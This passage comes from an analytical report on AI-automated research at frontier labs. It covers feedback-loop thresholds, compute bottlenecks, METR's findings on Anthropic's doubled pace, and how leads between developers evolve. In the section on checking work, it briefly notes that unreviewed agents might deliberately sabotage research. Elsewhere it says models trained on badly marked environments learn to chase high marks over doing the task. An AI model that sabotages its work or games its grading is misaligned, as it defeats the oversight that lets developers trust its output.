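Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much faster than others. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step used no compute at all, the whole process would be only twice as efficient, because the other step would still use as much compute as before. Progress could speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step.

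Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. Algorithms that can be improved further could sustain rapid progress for longer.

AI might also improve more at research tasks that a program can check than at other work. The loop could then speed up progress on benchmarks while doing much less for the economy. METR found acceleration at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, so its evidence cannot rule this out.

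Cunningham and colleagues describe a further loop, through revenue. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these help build a better model. A developer that withholds a model gets less of this benefit because it isn't selling the model to the public. Withholding therefore strengthens compounding only if the faster research improves the next model more than the chips that the lost sales would have paid for.

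### What a doubled pace implies

A developer whose research pace has doubled could be on either side of the threshold. Progress could be twice as fast just after a one-off jump, permanently in a loop with a strength of 0.5, or briefly in a self-sustaining loop that is still accelerating. The useful evidence is how the pace changes next, and whether that change happens without extra people and chips.

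If λ and β were both 1, a single doubling of research effort in October 2025 would have left Anthropic only 1.2 times as fast as normal by October 2026. METR thinks some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which is evidence against a single jump. But Anthropic's staff also received better models during the year, partly because training compute kept growing. Those models could have sped up their research even if the feedback loop would stall without more compute.

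If the doubled pace is real and mostly due to AI, it is evidence about the returns to research effort. Suppose Anthropic's algorithms became nine times as efficient in a year, which is two ordinary years of gains, while hiring and new chips tripled research effort and AI doubled it again, for a sixfold increase. With λ and β both at 1, the pace should have fallen by a third, because a ninefold improvement would have made the next one nine times as hard to find. For the pace to double with λ still at 1, β would have to be about 0.5. That would make *r* equal to 2, and full automation would be well past the threshold in this model.

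This is some reason to take compounding seriously, but METR's result has other explanations. Research effort may have risen more than sixfold, and some of the measured acceleration may come from Anthropic catching up to the frontier or from a few good human ideas. METR's figure also covers total progress, not algorithmic progress alone.

Developers could narrow the range considerably with records they probably already keep. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on growth in algorithmic efficiency, spending on staff, experiments and AI research agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

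## Do compute, data and human judgement cap the speed-up?

If a research manager would gain far more from doubling her compute than from doubling her researchers, she is short of chips for experiments. AI that only supplies more labour will not speed her up much, because the new researchers will queue for the same machines. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute as one of five inputs that could hold back the feedback loop, along with human labour, inference compute (the computation needed to run a model), training compute and data.

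### Why extra labour can run into a ceiling

Let K be experiment compute, L research labour, whether human or AI, and Y the research effort they produce together. Economists often combine two inputs like this:

Y = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute counts when K and L both equal 1. ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The earlier σ was for a different pair of inputs, code and a researcher's other work, so it may have a different value.

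When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output then approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute:

highest possible Y = a^(1/ρ) · K

Suppose *a* is 0.5, ρ is −1 (so σ is 0.5) and compute, K, is fixed at 1. When labour, L, is 1, output, Y, is also 1. Ten times the labour raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, output approaches 1/0.5, or 2, and only more compute can raise that ceiling.

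Other values of σ give very different results, with *a* still at 0.5 and K at 1:

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.8 there is a ceiling, but a developer could multiply its research effort several times before coming near it. So even if compute must eventually limit progress, it may not do so soon.

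### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the standard model of research. They asked when software progress would explode if AI could replace human researchers but the stock of chips stayed fixed. With λ for duplicated effort and β for how much harder ideas become to find, their conditions are:

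- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − a)λ must be greater than β. Davidson and Houlden's condition, that half of λ exceeds β, is this case with *a* at 0.5.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what companies bought. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace people with chips will use more compute per employee. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a σ of 2.58 means six times as much compute per employee, while a σ of 0.5 means only 1.4 times as much. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

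Their baseline version uses raw research compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that labour can easily replace compute and there is no ceiling. Their other version uses the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

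The answer reverses because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computation became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if chips could replace people. But frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment of near-frontier size became more expensive. Wages still fell as a share of research spending, so companies were spending relatively more on experiments even as the price rose, as they would if they had no good substitute for them.

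The second result depends heavily on an assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every case. If companies ran fewer of them as the price rose, the data would not show it and the estimate of σ would be too low. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

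The baseline version has better data, but its use of raw compute as the input is doubtful. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed enormously. We can't infer much from either version about a developer with a hundred times its present research labour, because no company in the sample was ever in that position.

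### How large an experiment has to be

The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers can test ideas cheaply. If a small model is enough, they can afford more experiments every year as prices fall, but if they need something close to the largest model, experiments become more expensive again with each new generation.

Researchers already test most ideas at small scale and extrapolate. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, the chips needed for one full-size test can run a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind, however large, does not change their conclusion, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. To keep raising the cap on the speed-up, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small runs.

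AI could also improve the choice of experiments. If one idea in 20 works and an AI filters the ideas so that one in five of those tested works, the same compute yields four times as many successes. Early evidence comes from a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Chan and colleagues, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But filtering also has a limit, since even a perfect filter would yield only 20 times as many successes in this example.

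Some improvements don't show up in small tests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each input, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and 4 times as efficient in runs 100,000 times larger. A team testing it on a small model might not keep it, and a developer with a fixed stock of chips would never reach the scale at which the gain is large.

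Researchers at Epoch AI have contributed to both sides of this debate. Posts in its newsletter discuss such scale-dependent improvements, and Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Ho, of Epoch AI, and Whitfill on whether experiment compute is a bottleneck. But a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found it possible that returns to research are high enough for an explosion, although Whitfill and Wu describe its evidence as imperfect and mixed. The study used the condition that applies when σ is above 1, where compute is not a bottleneck, so its finding does not rule one out.

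Davidson thinks scale-dependence is probably only a small drag, because companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress every few months. In his example, a company that instead compares new methods with five-year-old ones on today's largest runs would credit a design with a fourfold gain, much of which came from growing compute. A company that measures every few months would have recorded a 1.1-fold gain when it adopted the design and would count most of the later benefit as scaling. Its record would be closer to what it could achieve with fixed compute. But Davidson is guessing that companies measure this often, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

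### Getting more from the same chips

AI can also relieve a shortage of chips by getting more out of each one. In a presentation to investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing, its co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 4, a developer can train the same model on a quarter of the compute, and two such multipliers together would cut the compute to a sixteenth. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026), Brown expects the process to speed up as Claude finds multipliers by itself.

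A multiplier reduces the compute needed for an experiment of any given quality, but it does the same for the final training run. If the developer uses the saved compute to train a more ambitious model, experiments close to the new frontier need as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. Multipliers help a lot if small experiments are informative and much less if they aren't.

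More efficient low-level code has a similar effect. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose improvements cut a language model's training time by 1%. That saving is worth having on a very expensive run but would hardly raise the ceiling.

Anthropic has described a much larger gain in adapting software to new hardware. It told investors that Mythos Preview took about three days to get one of its models running on AMD's MI355X chips, with "basically no human intervention". Anthropic says such work used to take dozens of engineers six to twelve months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* notes that the three days covered only processing prompts, at what Anthropic called "a useful level of performance". A year earlier, an AI agent built by AMD researchers got only 19 of 30 comparable pieces of code right.

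If this claim is accurate, the task was done 60 to 120 times faster, which lets Anthropic use a new type of chip months earlier and choose from more suppliers. But the claim comes from a company selling shares, and faster software doesn't speed up the factories and power stations that limit how many chips anyone can install.

### Chips to run the AI researchers

AI systems that do research need chips to run, and a chip running one is unavailable for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of copies of an AI researcher that can run equals the available inference compute times the software's efficiency, divided by the compute one copy needs.

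Suppose a developer has two units of chips and splits them equally between experiments and AI researchers, again with *a* at 0.5 and ρ at −1. Its output is 1. If it moves half a unit from experiments to AI researchers, it gets more ideas but fewer tests, and output falls to 0.75.

If the AI researchers need only a quarter as many chips to do the same work, output rises to 1.6 with the equal split. If the developer also moves a third of a unit from AI researchers to experiments, output rises to about 1.8. As the number of chips the AI researchers need falls towards zero, nearly all the chips can go to experiments, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. More efficient AI researchers therefore raise the limit by freeing chips for experiments, but this gain runs out once almost every chip is running them.

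Research competes with paying customers for the same hardware. Anthropic manages its chips as "one fungible pool of compute", according to Tom's Hardware, so it can presumably move many of them between the two. Its revenue per unit of compute more than quadrupled between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to share offering documents reported by Infobae. On average, keeping a unit of compute for research therefore costs Anthropic over four times as much in lost sales as it did in early 2025, unless it has spare capacity or customers would not have bought the extra output. Research has to become correspondingly more valuable to justify the same allocation.

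### Training runs and data

A developer still has to train the next model, however fast the research goes. Suppose it spends six months on research and then three months on training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle takes 3.6 months instead of nine, which is 2.5 times as fast. Even instant research would make the cycle only three times as fast.

Developers can avoid much of this delay. They can use more chips at once, start one run before another finishes, or keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. They can also use a compute multiplier to shorten a run, but the resulting model will be less capable than the one a full-length run would have produced. The Indian Express's dates for Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 suggest that the company completed a new model every month or two between July and October. The dates don't show how long each run took,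 since the runs may have overlapped, but better models evidently arrived more often than once or twice a year.

Data could also become scarce, particularly for the later stages of training, which require training environments. These consist of tasks for a model to attempt and a way of marking the results. AI can help produce both, and Chan and colleagues say that AI-generated data is becoming increasingly important. But if the marking is wrong, the model learns to get high marks instead of doing the task well.

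This is a bigger problem for research than for ordinary programming, because training environments probably favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, as Naam thinks benchmarks do. Long projects also produce little data. If an attempt takes an agent eight hours, one copy can finish only three a day. A developer with enough chips can make up for this by running thousands of copies in parallel. But if it takes three months to find out whether a research direction was good, extra copies will not produce the first answer sooner.

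### Checking the work and choosing what to do

Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers can generate more experiments, code and decisions that need review than people could. Suppose a team can properly check 100 changes a week and its agents begin producing 800. The team can slow the agents down to the speed of review or let 700 changes a week through unchecked. The second choice removes the delay, but an unnoticed bug might spoil weeks of experiments, or an agent might deliberately sabotage the research.

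So human review limits a developer only as far as the developer insists on it. The limit may also loosen, because agents leave detailed logs, AI tools can help check them, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to read it. But Chan and colleagues also warn that people who stop doing hands-on work may lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes.

Choosing the direction of research is harder to skip. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that cannot easily replace each other, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

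Only the second effect removes the human limit. If only people can do 20% of the work, and no task can substitute for another, Amdahl's law limits research to five times its old speed. If a more capable AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks, the limit doubles to ten times. If each doubling of the technology level halved the human share, the limit would rise as fast as the technology and might never hold research back. If judgement about what to work on proves hard to automate, the limit would stay the same even as the number of AI copies grew. The model by design leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so one of those might limit research once judgement is automated.

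### Does a doubled pace rule out a cap?

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is some evidence against the most pessimistic views about compute. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that progress has sped up even though only labour, not compute, has grown faster than before. With *a* at 0.5 and σ at 0.2, no amount of extra labour could have raised research effort by more than a fifth. With σ at 0.5, doubling research effort would have taken infinite labour. Davidson concludes that strong bottleneck views are wrong. He still thinks compute could start to limit progress later, which he always considered the more plausible version of the bottleneck view.

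This argument holds only if research compute grew no faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably grew faster. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute.

Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute followed its usual trend, labour would have to increase 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. If both inputs doubled relative to trend, the pace would also double, but the extra labour alone would raise it only to 1.46 times the old rate, which is 46% of the gain. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

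If Tadepalli is right, the doubled pace is also almost no evidence about σ, because doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort whether the two inputs replace each other easily or not at all. He infers his premise from what Anthropic had reason to do, not from a record of what it did. But the premise fits the evidence on individual productivity fairly well, since a researcher uplift of around 2 is closer to a doubling of labour than to the 3.5-fold increase that would otherwise be needed.

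### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR looked for limits inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It added that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so "we are not confident in our current assessment". thezvi quotes both statements and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot see what changed METR's assessment or in which direction.

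The finding is also narrower than "no bottlenecks" suggests. A chip shortage could halve the benefit of extra AI labour without preventing further progress. METR's list does not include human review or the choice of research direction. Anthropic will also keep adding hardware during those 12 months, partly under an agreement for up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, so the finding is not a forecast of what would happen with a fixed stock of hardware. Davidson counts the finding as some evidence against the worry about scale-dependent algorithms, but a company whose training runs keep growing can keep discovering methods that work only at larger scale.

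Still, METR saw enough inside Anthropic to have a fair chance of noticing if researchers were already spending most of their time waiting for chips. Its judgement is a reason to doubt that the speed-up is about to hit a hard limit, but only a weak reason to expect it to keep growing. METR itself sees a significant risk that it will.

### How a cap would show itself

The clearest sign of a compute cap would be that algorithmic progress stopped speeding up while AI labour kept increasing, then picked up when new chips arrived. That recovery would help distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of good ideas, because new hardware would help much less if researchers had used up the easy improvements.

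A developer could test now whether it is close to its ceiling by doubling the agent budget of some randomly chosen teams and the experiment budget of others, then comparing the results after a few months. It would be close if the extra agents achieved almost nothing and the extra experiments achieved a lot. In the example with σ at 0.5, once labour has grown tenfold, doubling it again adds only 5% to output, whereas doubling experiment compute adds 83%.

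How a developer allocates compute and staff time would give a rougher indication. When σ is below 1 and labour becomes abundant, another chip for experiments becomes more valuable relative to another AI researcher, so the developer should move compute from agents to experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how companies distribute compute and how researchers spend their time. If human judgement were the cap, people would spend more and more of the week on review while the queue of unchecked work grew. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing compute allocation and measures of how well people oversee agents, and includes a first snapshot for the company.

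One public chart appears to be evidence against a cap, though it is weak evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, drew attention to the chart, which is on a slide from the investor presentation. It shows the company's compute multiplier for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) on code between July 2024 and October 2026. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so growth at a steady rate would appear as a straight line. Coxon reads the line as curving upwards, which would mean that algorithmic progress was still accelerating. But the axis has no numbers, a footnote describes the points as approximate and purely illustrative, and Infobae reports that one outlet could not independently confirm where the slide came from. Even a precise chart would not be enough without figures for the growth in Anthropic's experiment compute, because a company that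 kept adding chips fast enough could produce the same curve with σ well below 1.

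## Does a faster leader pull away from its rivals?

Even if nothing caps a developer's speed-up, its lead grows only if its rivals speed up less or later. *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicts that automated research will most help the companies already in front, which would be "most able to get even further ahead". Whether compounding widens a lead depends on whether the lead is measured in capability or in time.

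### A follower on the same path

Let A be a developer's capability, and suppose its pace depends only on A:

dA/dt = f(A)

If better models speed up research, f rises with A. Two developers with the same chips, staff and skill have the same f. Suppose the follower is now where the leader was τ (tau) months ago. It will then make the same progress that the leader made from that point, so

follower's A at time t = leader's A at time t − τ

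This stays true however much time passes, so the lead time τ never changes. The capability gap is whatever the leader has gained in the last τ months:

capability gap = lead time × leader's average pace over that time

When compounding raises the pace, the gap widens in points but not in months. This holds even if the feedback loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself, because the follower crosses the same threshold τ months later. If progress then slows, the gap in points narrows again.

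Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A seven-month gap equals 4.7 points at the old pace and nearly 9 at the new one. Measured in points, the Americans could therefore appear to be pulling away even if the Chinese developers were no further behind in time.

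A fixed lead time can still become very valuable. At 150 points a year, a four-month lead would equal 50 points, which is more than the best public score rose between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026. A leader that far ahead might be able to do things that nobody else could do or defend against, but only for four months.

### What withholding adds

The leader and the follower may speed up at different levels of capability. If the leader sells its research tools, the follower can use them before it can build its own.

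In this invented example, both developers gain 15 points a year, and the follower is 5 points, or four months, behind. The leader then builds a model that doubles its pace to 30 points a year. In every row of results below except the last, the developers have equal resources.

| What happens | Capability gap | How long ago the leader passed the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
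|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 5 points | 4 months | 4 months |
| The leader releases it at once, and both double their pace | 5 points | 2 months | 2 months |
| The leader withholds it, and the follower doubles its pace four months later with its own equivalent | 10 points | 4 months | 4 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace, for a whole year | 20 points | 8 months | 16 months |

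If the leader releases its model immediately, both developers speed up on the same day. The gap stays at 5 points, but the follower now covers 5 points in two months, so the lead falls from four months to two. If the leader withholds the model, the follower spends four months at the old pace while the leader moves at the new one. This adds 5 points to the gap and keeps the lead at four months.

In this example, withholding the model therefore protects the leader's lead but does not lengthen it. Keeping it private for longer than four months adds nothing, because by then the follower has built its own model.

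The leader needs some further advantage to open the 20-point gap in the last row. After four months, the follower reaches the level at which the leader doubled its pace, but it doesn't speed up. It may lack the chips to run thousands of agents, or the leader's speed may come from a method the follower hasn't discovered. The two measures of time also differ in this case. The leader passed the follower's level eight months ago, but the follower would need 16 months to reach the leader's present level because it still moves at half the leader's pace. A lead reported "in months" could mean either figure.

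A leader that releases its models after a delay ends up in between. If it releases this model after two months, the gap becomes 7.5 points, or three months at the new pace. If it always waits two months and the pace keeps doubling, the lead then falls to 2.5 months, then 2.25, and approaches two. Over time, the delay before release matters more than the original lead.

That conclusion assumes the follower gets as much from a rented model as the leader gets from its own. In practice, the leader also has its own code, training methods and experience, and it can bar customers from using the model for some kinds of research. The true lead should therefore fall more slowly.

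### When resources are unequal

Developers are not equally well resourced, and this can change lead time even without any compounding. Suppose the follower progresses at a fraction *c* of the pace the leader had when it was at the same level. After *t* months,

lead time = starting lead time + (1 − c) × t

If *c* is 0.8, the follower needs 15 months to make the progress the leader made in 12, and the lead grows by 2.4 months every year. The formula holds whether the pace is constant or rising. Unequal resources lengthen the lead in time, and compounding makes each month of lead a larger gap in capability.

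Compute, revenue and talent can all make one developer faster than another, though talented staff can leave and take what they know to a rival.

A follower can also have a *c* above 1, since catching up is usually easier than leading. If *c* is 1.25, the follower gains three months a year, and a four-month lead disappears in 16 months.

Anthropic seems to have been catching up in this way. On Epoch AI's scores, Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.8 points behind the best public model when it came out in November 2025. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was only 0.3 points behind. The margin of error on each score is larger than either difference, but the change fits Todd's explanation of Anthropic's fast progress. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but by June this had only brought its public models roughly level with OpenAI's.

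Leaders can also slow down deliberately. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If a leader stops for two months while an equally fast rival carries on, the leader loses two months of its lead. Every leader therefore has a reason to want its rivals to stop too.

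### Does the leader try harder?

The analysis so far has held each developer's effort fixed. Economists who study research races instead ask how hard each firm will choose to work. They use the term "increasing dominance" for races in which the leader tends to extend its lead.

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) models two firms in a race where the gap between them depends on their efforts and luck. It finds that the race tends to move towards whichever position gives the two firms the greater combined payoff (profits minus the cost of effort).

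To see why, suppose two firms earn 4 each when they are level, but 11 and 1 when one is far ahead. The leader would lose 7 by being caught, whereas the laggard would gain only 3 by catching up. The leader has more at stake, so it will usually work harder. Now suppose they earn 5 each when level, and 7 and 1 when far apart. The laggard would gain 4 and the leader would lose only 2, so the laggard has the stronger motive. (These payoffs are invented.)

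Costs can also favour the leader. Once one firm is far enough ahead, both may reduce their effort, and the money they save makes a lopsided race better for the two firms combined than a close one. But in some of Budd and colleagues' simulations, the laggard could work harder than the leader even though all the other effects favoured the leader.

The AI industry probably looks more like the first example. Competition between equally good models pushes prices down, and the first company to automate research might win a very large prize. But the theory assumes that firms care about profit, and Big Technology describes Google, Meta and SpaceX as "profit-insensitive" in AI. A rich company that is willing to keep spending regardless of the expected return won't give up just because it is behind.

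Laggards may also choose worse research projects. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that each have a fixed research budget and choose between two approaches. If both choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them stays the same. A laggard that wants to catch up therefore has a reason to choose the other approach, even if it is less likely to work.

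Suppose approach A works half the time and approach B works 40% of the time. If both firms choose A, the laggard cannot catch up. If the laggard chooses B, it has a 20% chance of succeeding while the leader fails, which narrows the gap by one step. But it also has a 30% chance of failing while the leader succeeds, so on average the gap grows by a tenth of a step. In equilibrium the firms choose partly at random, with the leader choosing A more often.

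Cabral proves this only when the two approaches are almost equally promising; if A is much better than B, both firms choose A. His main result also requires the leader to be well ahead. He warns that the assumption of two firms is "quite important". In a sailing race between two boats, the leader can copy the other boat's every move, but it cannot copy a whole fleet. Perhaps five to seven companies are competing at the AI frontier, so his result is only a hint about what happens there. He also conjectures that a laggard would do better if it could see the leader's choice first, which is one reason for a leader to keep its methods secret.

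This theory doesn't cover AI that does research. In the theory, the leader pulls ahead by trying harder or picking better projects, whereas a developer with better research tools could pull ahead with the same effort. The theory is most useful as a warning not to assume that a rival will keep its old pace after the leader speeds up.

### The dispute over national leads

In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic argues that AI which improves AI could help preserve America's lead over China. It reasons that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. It expects this effect to strengthen as AI does more of the research, so that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. It thinks the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they enforce chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying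 American models.

The formula for unequal resources gives how slowly Chinese developers would have to move for this to happen. Starting from a seven-month lead in May 2026, America would have about 20 months to reach the target by the start of 2028. A 12-month lead would require Chinese developers to move at 75% of the pace American developers had at the same level, and a 24-month lead would require only 15% of that pace.

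Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A developer with equal labour and an eleventh of the compute would improve its software at 34% of the normal pace, according to the formula Tadepalli used (1/11 raised to the power 0.45). If Chinese progress as a whole slowed to that pace, America's lead would grow by about eight months a year and reach 20 months by the start of 2028.

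So Anthropic's range is arithmetically possible. But the calculation treats each country as a single laboratory and assumes that Chinese developers would have to discover everything for themselves. It also doesn't involve compounding, since compute alone would produce the lead.

Self-improvement may not keep a developer ahead if it sells access to its latest model. Suppose an American company uses its model to build a better one, uses that to build a third, and then sells access to the third. A Chinese competitor can use the third model to build a fourth without having paid to develop the first two. Faster self-improvement would then help anyone who can use the latest model, and the original leader might even fall behind.

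The company could respond by keeping its best model in-house, selling only weaker or more specialised versions, or limiting how much computation outsiders can buy. Even if it did none of these, the follower in the earlier example would halve the leader's lead time but not overtake it. To overtake the leader, the follower would need another advantage, such as more chips or lower costs from letting others do the early research.

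Anthropic accepts the main point of the objection. It says Chinese laboratories stay close partly by using American models for their own AI research, and in its pessimistic scenario, continued access helps them nearly catch up. The disagreement is therefore about whether America can deny them access. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because it competes with the companies it wants governments to restrict.

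The record so far does not show the lead lengthening. Since 2023, it has varied between four and 14 months. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. The best American model was then about 8 points ahead, or about six or seven months of progress at 15 points a year.

Anthropic would reply that smuggled chips, overseas data centres and copying kept the lead short. That may well be true, but it means America's compute advantage has not been enough to lengthen the lead under the controls that existed. The record also ends before Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4, and American developers' internal speed-ups were probably smaller for most of the period it covers.

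### How often the best model changes

If the leader were pulling away, one developer should stay on top for longer and longer. Epoch AI tracked which released model had the highest score on its index from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models held the top position, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median stay was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

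This is good evidence that no single model stays ahead for long, but weaker evidence that no developer does. In about half of the changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. If a company releases a slightly better model every month, each model will lead only briefly, even if no rival ever catches the company. On the scores Epoch AI lists, an OpenAI model led from August 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro led.

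OpenAI's margin over the next developer is more informative:

| Date | OpenAI's best model | Best model from another developer | OpenAI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 0.3 |

Less than seven weeks after a leader appeared to be pulling away in April, the lead was equal to about a week of progress. The scores are also too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a new leader, and notes that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

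OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, then led for nearly another year before a rival overtook it. This shows that a long lead can disappear. It doesn't show that a lead in research tools would also disappear, because models of that generation could do little AI research.

The economist DeLong goes further in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, writing that if the top model's lead over the rest has shrunk from 26% to 6%, the industry is no longer "winner-take-all". Percentages are a poor measure of that lead because the index has no natural zero. A score of 161 is 5% higher than 153, but subtracting 100 from every score would turn the same 8-point gap into 15% without changing how far apart the models are in capability. Points are therefore the better unit. DeLong is also writing about who earns money from AI, and one company could move ahead in research even while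 prices fell towards cost.

All of these comparisons leave out withheld models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by late February 2026. If Mythos Preview would have scored about as well as Fable 5 later did, Anthropic was 3 points ahead of every public model in early March, although the table above shows it 2.4 points behind. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later and may already have been using some version of it, so it is unknown which company was ahead that month.

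Finding out whether a leader is pulling away would require internal scores from at least two developers, on the same tests and dated the same way. METR has seen such scores for Anthropic. If METR or another evaluator also obtained them from OpenAI, it could publish how the gap had changed without revealing how either company made its progress.

### Several leaders at once

The leading developers could all move away from everyone else without gaining on one another. Suppose three companies each progress at 30 points a year and all other developers progress at 15. If the slower developers start 8 points behind, they will be 23 points behind after a year, though the top position could still change hands among the three leaders every seven weeks.

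On the public record, not all developers outside this group are falling behind. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch AI gave it the same score that OpenAI's o3 had reached three months earlier. In April 2026, Grok 4.3 Beta scored slightly below GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old. But Meta's Muse Spark, released the same month, was only about four months behind. A rich company can evidently fall much further behind within a year, or narrow the gap quickly.

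Outsiders can also buy better research tools as the leaders improve them. Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested public models in November 2026 and found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. Developers who use those models should speed up too, though they may not have enough chips to benefit as much as the leaders.

When several companies lead, one company's decision to withhold a model matters less, because outsiders can buy the equivalent from whichever leader releases it first. Anthropic's customers waited at least fifteen weeks for a Mythos-class model. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, about eight weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored as well as Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's release therefore cut the public's wait for that level of general capability almost in half, though the two models may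 differ as research assistants.

The gap between the leaders and everyone else would therefore widen most if all the leaders withheld their best models at the same time. They could do so without an agreement, since each might have its own reasons. Axios's November report on the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that this may already have begun. But if one leader sells access to its best model because it needs revenue, outsiders get the tools and the other leaders lose much of the benefit of holding back.

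## How quickly do outsiders catch up by other routes?

Outsiders can gain on a leader even when no company sells its best model. They can read research papers, hire the leader's staff, try what they hear has worked, train on the outputs of older models, steal the withheld one, or wait until the leader's results become cheaper to reproduce. Withholding a model blocks only some of these routes.

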